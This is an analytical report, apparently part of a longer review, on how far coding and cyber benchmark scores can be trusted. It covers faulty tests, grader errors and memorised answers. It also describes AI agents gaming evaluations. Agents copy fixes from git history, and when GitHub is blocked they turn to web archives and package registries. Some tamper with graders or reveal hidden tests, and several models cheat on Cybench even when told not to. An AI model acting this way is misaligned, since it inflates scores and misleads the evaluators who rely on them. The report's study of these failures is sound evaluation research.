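In the same post, OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it published an audit of that benchmark too, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

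- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

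The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286, which could mean that the filter was accurate, or that people who see only suspect tasks tend to find fault with them. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through, and any faults there would raise the total. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are easy to overlook because a passed attempt gives a reviewer no reason to look for a problem.

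### What other audits found in the same benchmarks

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, looking only for tests that are too strict. They gave two language models each task's text and tests, but not the original fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix by a competent developer would pass. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

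These judgments seem fairly reliable. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, the method flagged 89% of 112 tasks that human auditors had found too strict, and 4% of 94 tasks that both human reviewers and coding agents had treated as fine.

The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may just be harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the originals, and 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. So some of the 61% are probably wrong, but many of the original failures look like false fails. Counting all of the 61% as solved would add between 6.6 and 12 points to each agent's score.

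Scale AI reached a similar conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro, its own benchmark. Dan and colleagues, who work there and at the AI company Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 public tasks with a mixture of AI audits and human checks. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
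| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or test environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the benchmark, but that isn't the share of tasks that gave wrong results. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader ran only the relevant tests instead of a project's full set. Another 15 repairs fixed no defect. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements are closer to what OpenAI meant by a broken task.

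When engineers changed an instruction in response to one of the AI audits, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team released the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence that a task is fair than a reviewer's opinion, because it shows that someone could solve the task from the instruction.

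Scores on the repaired benchmark are much higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5% on the 642 remaining tasks. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, a post on his programming blog, says OpenAI reported a score of 64.6% on the original. That is about 472 passes, so even if Sol had failed all 89 of the tasks that Scale discarded, removing them would have raised its score only to about 74%. The other 22 points must come from the repairs or from differences in the test setup. Dan and colleagues also cut off the network so that models couldn't download existing fixes, which can only have lowered scores.

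Some repairs made the tasks easier by stating names and values in the instructions that a model previously had to guess, but a fair test would have stated them from the start. The rise in Sol's score is strong evidence that false fails had been lowering it.

### Datacurve's audit and how to correct a score

None of these audits measures how often the grader wrongly passes or fails an attempt. Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data, tried to measure this in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and collected three attempts at each from ten model configurations. It then used a language model to judge whether each patch did what the task asked. Noqta, a technology site, reports 789 attempts.

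The judge disagreed with the grader on about 32% of the attempts, with a published breakdown of 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails. VentureBeat wrote that the grader accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Noqta labels the two figures the false positive and false negative rates in its table. These descriptions suggest that 24% of correct patches failed.

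If the grader's total error rate is 32%, the 24% and 8.5% figures must be shares of all attempts, since they add up to about that total. If the grader had instead misjudged 24% of correct patches and 8.5% of wrong ones, its overall error rate would fall between those two numbers, depending on the mix of patches. This inference assumes that the total is Datacurve's own result, as VentureBeat reports, and not a sum that somebody made later.

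If the figures are shares of all attempts, correcting a score is simple:

correct share = pass rate − false passes + false fails

Suppose 50 of 100 attempts pass, but 8.5 of those passes are false and 24 of the 50 failures are correct patches. The model then solved the task in 65.5 attempts (41.5 real passes plus 24 correct patches that failed), so its score of 50% is 15.5 points too low.

The grader in this example is much worse than the published figures suggest. It rejected 24 of the 65.5 correct patches (37%) and accepted 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones (25%).

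The same correction doesn't work for every model, because Datacurve's figures are averages over ten configurations from the spring of 2026 and the share of errors depends on the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, so false fails can be at most 20% of its attempts, not 24%. A developer or buyer who wants to correct a particular score needs an audit of that model's own patches.

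The figures are also imprecise, because the 789 attempts cover only 30 tasks and a faulty test tends to fail every correct attempt at its task. In the worst case, where either all or none of a task's attempts are false fails, the 95% confidence interval around 24% runs from about 9% to 39%.

A language model's verdict can also be wrong. Scale's AI-assisted audits flagged 200 tasks in their last round, and human engineers found that the flags on 45 of them were wrong. Those audits judged tasks, while Datacurve's judged patches, so the error rates may differ.

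Datacurve published its audit along with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects. The tasks don't come from existing code changes, and Datacurve wrote a grader by hand for each one that checks what the software does, regardless of how it is implemented. According to Datacurve's judge, the graders produced 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails.

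*SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for software tests, provides some outside support. It used a language model to score each task's tests, partly on whether they avoided requiring one particular implementation. In DeepSWE, 110 of 113 tasks met its threshold, compared with 461 of 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. Writing tests specifically for the benchmark, as Datacurve did, probably avoids most of the faults, although both checks relied on language models.

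### How grader errors affect scores and rankings

False fails lower a score and false passes raise it, so the net effect depends on which are more common. Datacurve's figures imply that scores on SWE-Bench Pro were too low. Scores on SWE-bench Verified may be too high.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified to find false passes. Some of the new tests cover code that the original tests never ran. They wrote others to catch plausible but wrong patches that they had generated. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

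Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong, and a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. How many false passes a team finds depends partly on how thoroughly it checks. Added tests can also be too strict, so the 19.78% may include some correct patches.

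This result can be combined with the one from Aggarwal and Hu. The stronger tests took 16.6 points off the best agent's score of 78.8%, and looser tests would add between 6.6 and 12 points to a top agent's score. Together, these adjustments would give the best agent about 69% to 74%. This is only a guide to the direction of the net effect, because the two studies may not have used the same agents and both adjustments are probably too large. It suggests that a leading score on SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high, even though many of its tests are too strict.

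Grader errors also make models harder to tell apart. In the worked example, a correct patch had a 63% chance of passing and a wrong one had a 25% chance. If two models faced those odds and one correctly solved 10 percentage points more of the tasks, its score would be only about 4 points higher. Chance can produce a gap of that size on a benchmark with several hundred tasks.

DeepSWE's results fit this explanation. VentureBeat reports that models' scores on it spanned 70 points in May 2026, while the same models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro spanned about 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. But DeepSWE's reference solutions add more than five times as much code as SWE-Bench Pro's, so its greater difficulty alone may explain the wider spread.

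Flawed tests don't affect all models equally. One model may be better at guessing how the original programmers would have named a function, and another may write partial fixes that weak tests accept. These differences can change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores. Under the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues, the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified dropped to fifth place.

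Replacing a benchmark can also change how products rank. Artificial Analysis swapped SWE-Bench Pro for DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit history. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, although neither product had changed. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

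### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch that does what the issue asks may still not be good enough to use. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR (2026) had maintainers review patches that five models wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

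Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. To account for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. A model whose patches they would merge for 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

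After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automated grader's, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejected patches were false passes. The maintainers rejected some for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and others for being badly written or ignoring the project's conventions. A buyer who wants code that works may not mind bad style, but a company that has to maintain the code for years probably will.

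Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, on 27 issues, that had failed the automated tests, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks may be partly due to the small sample, since the true share of issues with a wrongly failed patch could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than the auditors. OpenAI would count a patch with correct behavior but poor style as wrongly failed, while a maintainer could still reject it.

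### What the auditors had to gain

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026, the day before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 64.6% on that benchmark, more than 15 points behind the 80% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Fable 5. Willison suggested that this gap might help explain the audit's timing. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* also connected the audit with the launch. OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified raises the same question, since METR notes that Anthropic's models had led that benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, so it was also criticizing its own work.

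Datacurve had more direct commercial reasons to find fault. McKay's *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry* lists private benchmarks among the company's products, and the headline of Brandom's *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI* (2025) presents it as a challenger to Scale AI, which owns SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve's investors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, according to Sacra's *Datacurve*, so it has no obvious reason to favor one of those developers over the others. It also published its tasks, harness and full logs of the agents' runs, so others can check its work.

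These interests may explain the timing of the audits, but the main finding doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI or Datacurve. Aggarwal and Hu, two researchers at Purdue University, flagged about as many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as OpenAI's engineers did. Scale, which had the most to lose from the criticism, also found 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions left out.

An auditor's interests can also affect what it measures. OpenAI counted broken tasks but didn't publish corrected scores for Sol and Fable 5, so its audit can't show how much of Fable 5's lead came from faulty tests. Scores on the repaired benchmark can't show this either. Sol trails the newer Fable 5.1 by only 3.6 points there, but both models score above 95%, which leaves little room for a gap.

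## Answers the model remembered or looked up in coding tests

A model can pass a fair coding test by reproducing someone else's fix instead of solving the problem itself. The original fixes for SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro are public online, so a model may have seen them during training (contamination) or may find them during the test (answer retrieval).

Contamination, where a model memorizes answers before the test, leaves little trace in the trajectory (the full log of the agent's steps). Researchers have to infer it from what the model can recite or how its score changes on unfamiliar material. Retrieval, where the agent looks up an answer during the test, happens through its commands, so anyone with the trajectory can look for it. The two problems need different remedies, because cutting off the internet doesn't remove a memorized answer, and choosing tasks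 newer than the model doesn't stop the agent from opening a folder that contains the fix.

### What models remember

OpenAI tested for contamination in the same February 2026 audit that found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, tests and original fix, and had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach based on earlier answers. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

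All three models reproduced some fixes or task texts. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of one task and returned details of its description and fix, including exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given part of a description that mentioned a missing username, and wrote a condition from the real fix that also covered a missing password. The example from Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Opus quoted a comment word for word, but the comment was in the project's public code until the fix deleted it, so Opus may have remembered the code and worked out the change from GPT-5's question.

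The probe can't show how many points the models gained from memory. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI's closest measure of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, or about 6 points. This is only a rough indication of the gain, because some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses and memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

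OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could produce a complete fix word for word.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models remember SWE-bench Verified tasks. They revealed each task to a model piece by piece, without any of the project's files, while human experts checked its responses for details that were not in the prompt. Every model tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows the project well could sometimes deduce.

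They then tried to measure the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, replaced the projects' own names throughout (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions within files and rewrote some code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same.

| Model | Original project (%) | Disguised project (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
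| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, which may be why its drop is the largest. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

The disguise might have lowered scores simply by making the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it passed 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This control is weaker than it looks, because the disguise had cut the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by only about a quarter. A quarter of 17% is about 4 points, and chance could easily hide a drop that small on 110 tasks.

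The drops probably reflect more than memorized fixes. A model that knows the layout of Django, a popular web framework, can find the faulty file quickly, as a programmer who knows Django would. In one Django task, the agent arrived at the same patch both times but needed 217 actions in the disguised version and 37 in the original. The 6 to 14 points are therefore an estimate of how much familiarity with these projects, including remembered fixes, raises scores. A buyer with private code should discount all of it, since the model won't be familiar with that code.

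No single correction will work for every model, because developers' training data differ. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a paper from November 2026, compares four base models, which are models that developers have not yet turned into assistants. It puts the leaked share of HumanEval, an older test of short Python functions, at 6.7% for Hy3-preview and 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash.

### How agents find the fix during a test

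Git, a program that tracks changes to a project, stores every version in a hidden folder. In many of the project copies that benchmarks give to agents, that folder still held versions from after the bug was fixed, so an agent could find the fix there. With internet access, it could also find the accepted fix on GitHub. A few tasks don't require a search. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes bug reports in SWE-bench Verified that spell out the fix and the files to change.

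Poolside, a company that trains coding models, caught one of its own models looking up answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the SWE-Bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model rose 20% (probably meaning 20 points) over a weekend during training. It reached about 64%, which would have put the model first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected a trick, and found that the agent was copying fixes from the git history. Someone had reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before.

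With the history removed, the agent tried to copy projects from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agent turned to web archives and to package registries, which store public software releases. A later release there would include the corrected file. Poolside could not block the web completely because some benchmarks need it for downloads. Telling the agent not to cheat reduced the copying but did not stop it.

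Poolside says it reran its tests on repaired copies before publishing Laguna's scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that an AI judge and a manual review found no significant cheating in the final runs. Poolside was checking its own model, but most developers don't mention any such check in their launch tables.

The weekend jump came during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards any attempt that passes the tests, even if the model copied the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) argues that this teaches models to look for answers to copy, and that they keep looking when there are none. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly all the models still tried to find it. They searched the git history, then git's internal storage, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden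 tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

Those attempts couldn't raise a score because there was no answer to find, but they suggest the same models would find an answer in a test with weaker protection. Gui's account of the cause fits what happened at Poolside, though the behavior alone can't show where a model learned it.

### How many points retrieval adds

Some of the most detailed figures come from a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and trains its own models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit, which covered 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. An AI agent read the full record of each attempt, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the git history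 in 9%. Of the attempts that passed, the model had retrieved the fix in 63%.

One agent came across a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests. Another tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, saw that the program installed on the test machine no longer had it, and inferred that a fix already existed.

Cursor then closed both routes by replacing each project's history with a single starting version and blocking all network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

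The 63% figure greatly overstates how much retrieval inflated the score:

- With both routes open, Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks. It retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 55% of all tasks, and passed the other 32% without retrieving it.
- If it could not have solved any of the retrieved tasks by itself, closing the routes would have left it with a score of about 32%.
- It actually scored 73.0%, so it must have solved tasks worth about 41 of those 55 points by itself.

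Opus 4.8 could solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer even without that help, so looking up answers added 14 points to its score rather than 55.

Even the 14-point drop is uncertain. The 73.0% score may be too high, because Cursor left package registries open, and Poolside's agent had tried to get a fix from a registry. It may also be too low, because blocking the web also blocked ordinary documentation. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt.

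Cursor's result is not evidence that Anthropic inflated its published score. The 87.1% was Cursor's own measurement. Anthropic's launch table listed 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is below even the 73.0% that Cursor measured with both routes closed, though the comparison is rough because the harnesses differ.

Retrieval can also exaggerate progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points at maximum effort. Closing both retrieval routes cut the lead to 6.0 points. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, while Opus 4.8 lost about 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at its two highest. GPT-5.5 lost between 1 and 3.4 points.

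Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding models and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has something to gain from casting doubt on public ones. But in its study, Cursor's own model had the biggest score drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud business measured the effect of git history separately in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They kept the internet off throughout and compared the public copies of SWE-Bench Pro with copies from which they had removed all later versions of the code. The table shows their results alongside the developers' own scores, all in percentages.

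| Model | Developer's score | Later versions available | Later versions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3 | 57.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.5 | 51.4 | 49.7 |

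Most of these models' scores barely changed without the later versions, though Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points and Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4. Qwen3.6 27B lost less than 2, but when Gupta and colleagues instructed it to inspect the history before editing, it scored 66.8%, 17 points more than without the later versions. Whether a leak raises a score can therefore depend on the tester's prompt.

The developers' scores are close to the ones in the last column. Across the 11 models with both scores, including three that the table omits, the developers' scores are higher by 1.5 points on average and by 4.3 points at most. In the clearest case, Qwen3-Coder Next could have scored almost 58% by using the leak, but its developer reported 44.3%.

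This is fairly good evidence that copying from git history did not greatly inflate the published scores of these models. It isn't conclusive, because the Amazon team's harness may get better performance from the models than the developers' harnesses do, which would hide some inflation. The comparison also leaves out newer models such as Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and newer Claude models look up more answers, according to Cursor's evidence.

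The studies disagree about individual models. Cursor found that Opus 4.6's score dropped by less than 1 point with both routes closed, while Gupta and colleagues found that git history alone accounted for 6.9 points. In *DeepSWE*, a talk about Datacurve's benchmark, Shi (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from git history 25% of the time and that GPT models never did. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5.4 had opened the exact fix in 5.3% of the tasks.

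Different prompts are a likely reason. The Amazon team's harness encouraged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, and a model that keeps exploring is more likely to come across the history. Jain similarly observed more attempts to retrieve answers when Cursor told the model to work without stopping. A retrieval rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

### Passing without a solution

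An agent that can tamper with the grading can pass a coding test without fixing the code. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to exploit weaknesses in eight benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving a single task, it got full or almost full marks on six of them and scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, the other two. The researchers blame the benchmarks for not adequately separating the agent from the system that scored it.

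The Berkeley team set out to break the benchmarks, so its result shows what a cheating agent could achieve. It doesn't show how any developer got its scores or how often ordinary models cheat. On the second point, Buntz mentions METR's 2025 finding that models such as OpenAI's o3 manipulated the scoring in up to 100% of attempts at certain tasks where they could see the scoring function.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version that Scale AI had repaired, and describes patches for 23 of them that pass the tests without properly solving the task. One of these patches is just a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. But in a public NVIDIA dataset based on other tasks, the audit confirmed only 9 of 384 passing attempts (2.3%) as hacks.

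Even occasional cheating can ruin a measurement if it happens on the tasks that most affect the result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. On one task, its interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

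METR calculated three time horizons, which differ only in how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest of METR's three figures puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure.

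Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model, because it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer, so 11.3 hours may well be too low for Sol. METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software work.

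OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, which is easier to believe because the post features Sol's cheating prominently.

### Whether looking things up should count

Programmers often look things up, and an agent that finds a ready-made fix may be doing what its user wants. Adams and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify, in which an agent working on a Terminal-Bench task about generating an image found a small, similar program on the website of the person who wrote it and used it for inspiration. They consider relating a new problem to a solved one an important engineering skill, and don't dismiss this as cheating.

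Jain replies that open web access is fine if the tester means to measure research skills, but that it changes what the score means. A SWE-Bench Pro score for an agent with web access is the share of bugs it can either fix or find a published fix for. That is useful to a company that wants to update old copies of open-source software, where fixes already exist. It is much less useful for predicting whether the agent can fix a new bug or a bug in private code, because nobody has published the answer.

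The objection is stronger against scores from closed tests. Customers usually let their agents read documentation, so a test that forbids it measures a less capable product than the one they use. Blocking only the answers is difficult because the same websites host answers and documentation. Poolside found that agents had good reasons to read other projects' code on GitHub. CAIS blocked GitHub's addresses and left the rest of the web open, and it warns that stronger models may find ways around its fixes.

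Writing new tasks avoids this trade-off, because even an agent with full web access can't find a fix that nobody has published. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, and many of its task writers maintain the projects involved. In a later version, Datacurve also removed the git history after the starting point and moved the grader to where the agent couldn't access it.

Gupta and colleagues measured 77.7% on DeepSWE for GPT-6 Astra and 74.5% for the older GPT-5.5. The tasks were new, so copied answers are unlikely to explain scores this high. But Datacurve has published the reference solutions, so future models' training data may include them. Answers to a private benchmark such as Cursor's stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't inspect its tasks and have to trust the company that owns it.

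## Why cyber scores are harder to check than coding scores

Agents look up answers in cyber tests as well as in coding tests. Cybench, a widely used cyber benchmark, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often post their solutions online afterwards. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often models use these solutions. They ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under each of three prompts, then checked all 1,518 trajectories for cheating.

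The agents had a command line, Python, and tools for searching and reading the web. The baseline prompt gave no instructions about cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from files on the test machine. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. A language model read each trajectory for signs of cheating, and a program searched it for suspicious commands. The language model then reconsidered any case where the two disagreed, and a person settled any disagreements that remained.

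| Prompt | Pass rate | Solve rate | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 8.5% |

The solve rate includes only passes without any sign of cheating. The standard row covers 21 models because Kouremetis and colleagues excluded a run in which Grok 4.20 barely acted.

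At baseline the pass rate was 15 points above the solve rate, but cheating probably added much less than 15 points. Models often looked up answers to tasks they could have solved anyway, as in Cursor's coding audit. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline and cheated on 11 of them, but it solved 20 without cheating under the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 passed ten at baseline and cheated on eight, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as fivefold inflation, but it solved nine without cheating under the standard prompt.

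A better estimate compares the baseline pass rate with the solve rate when the prompt forbids cheating. For the 21 models with valid runs under both prompts, these rates are 42.4% and 36.0%, a difference of about 6 points. With the severe prompt, the difference is about 7 points. These figures may be too high, because models still cheated on some tasks they could probably have solved without cheating. They are also averages over many models. Each model attempted each task once under each prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23.

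### Why earlier audits found so much less cheating

Two earlier audits had suggested that cheating on Cybench was rare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its own evaluation logs and found four Cybench passes in which the model had found the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues put this rate at about 0.3% of logs. The Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%.

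These percentages have different denominators. Dreadnode's 37.1% and Meerkat's 3.4% are shares of passes, while CAISI's 0.3% appears to be a share of all attempts. Dreadnode's baseline figure is 15.4% of all attempts (78 of 506). With matching denominators, Dreadnode's rate is still about 11 times Meerkat's and 50 times CAISI's.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the test setup. Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool and, at baseline, didn't tell them not to use it. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through a command line or Python. Dreadnode also judged searches by intent, so it counted a query that named the competition as cheating even if the model found nothing useful, but didn't count a search for a general hacking technique. The search may therefore not have helped in some of the 78 "cheated" passes. CAISI also tested older models, and it warns that its detection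 tool may have missed cases.

In Dreadnode's study, 37% of passes involved cheating at baseline, compared with 5.9% under the severe prompt, which is not far from Meerkat's 3.4%. The baseline result is therefore best read as what happens when a tester supplies web access and sets no rules, not as an estimate of how many passes are suspect in other evaluations.

Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result, because doubts about published scores could bring it customers. According to Kouremetis's (2026) blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, the company ran the tests on the Dreadnode Platform, which it sells. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen the same behavior. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study tried to get around the rules of its cyber tasks.

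In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called Cybench "saturated" because the model passed nearly 100% of the benchmark's tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues object that Anthropic calculated this rate from raw passes, without checking the trajectories. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate cyber skills, but none reports auditing the results for cheating. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic excludes cheated attempts from coding scores but applies no such check to cyber scores.

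That criticism of the reporting is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's score was wrong. Cheating could have raised the score only if the agent could reach the web or find a flag left on the test machine. In Dreadnode's runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 tasks at baseline, 15 of them without cheating, and solved 17 under the severe prompt. So the model did well on these tasks even without cheating, but it did not come close to 100% within Dreadnode's limit of 30 minutes and one attempt.

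At baseline, models tried to cheat on 167 tasks, and 161 of those involved a web search. Blocking the web would therefore have removed most of the cheating, but not all of it. Models also searched the test machine for flags or grading files on 15 tasks at baseline. Under the severe prompt, that number rose to 20, while web cheating fell to 25 tasks.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

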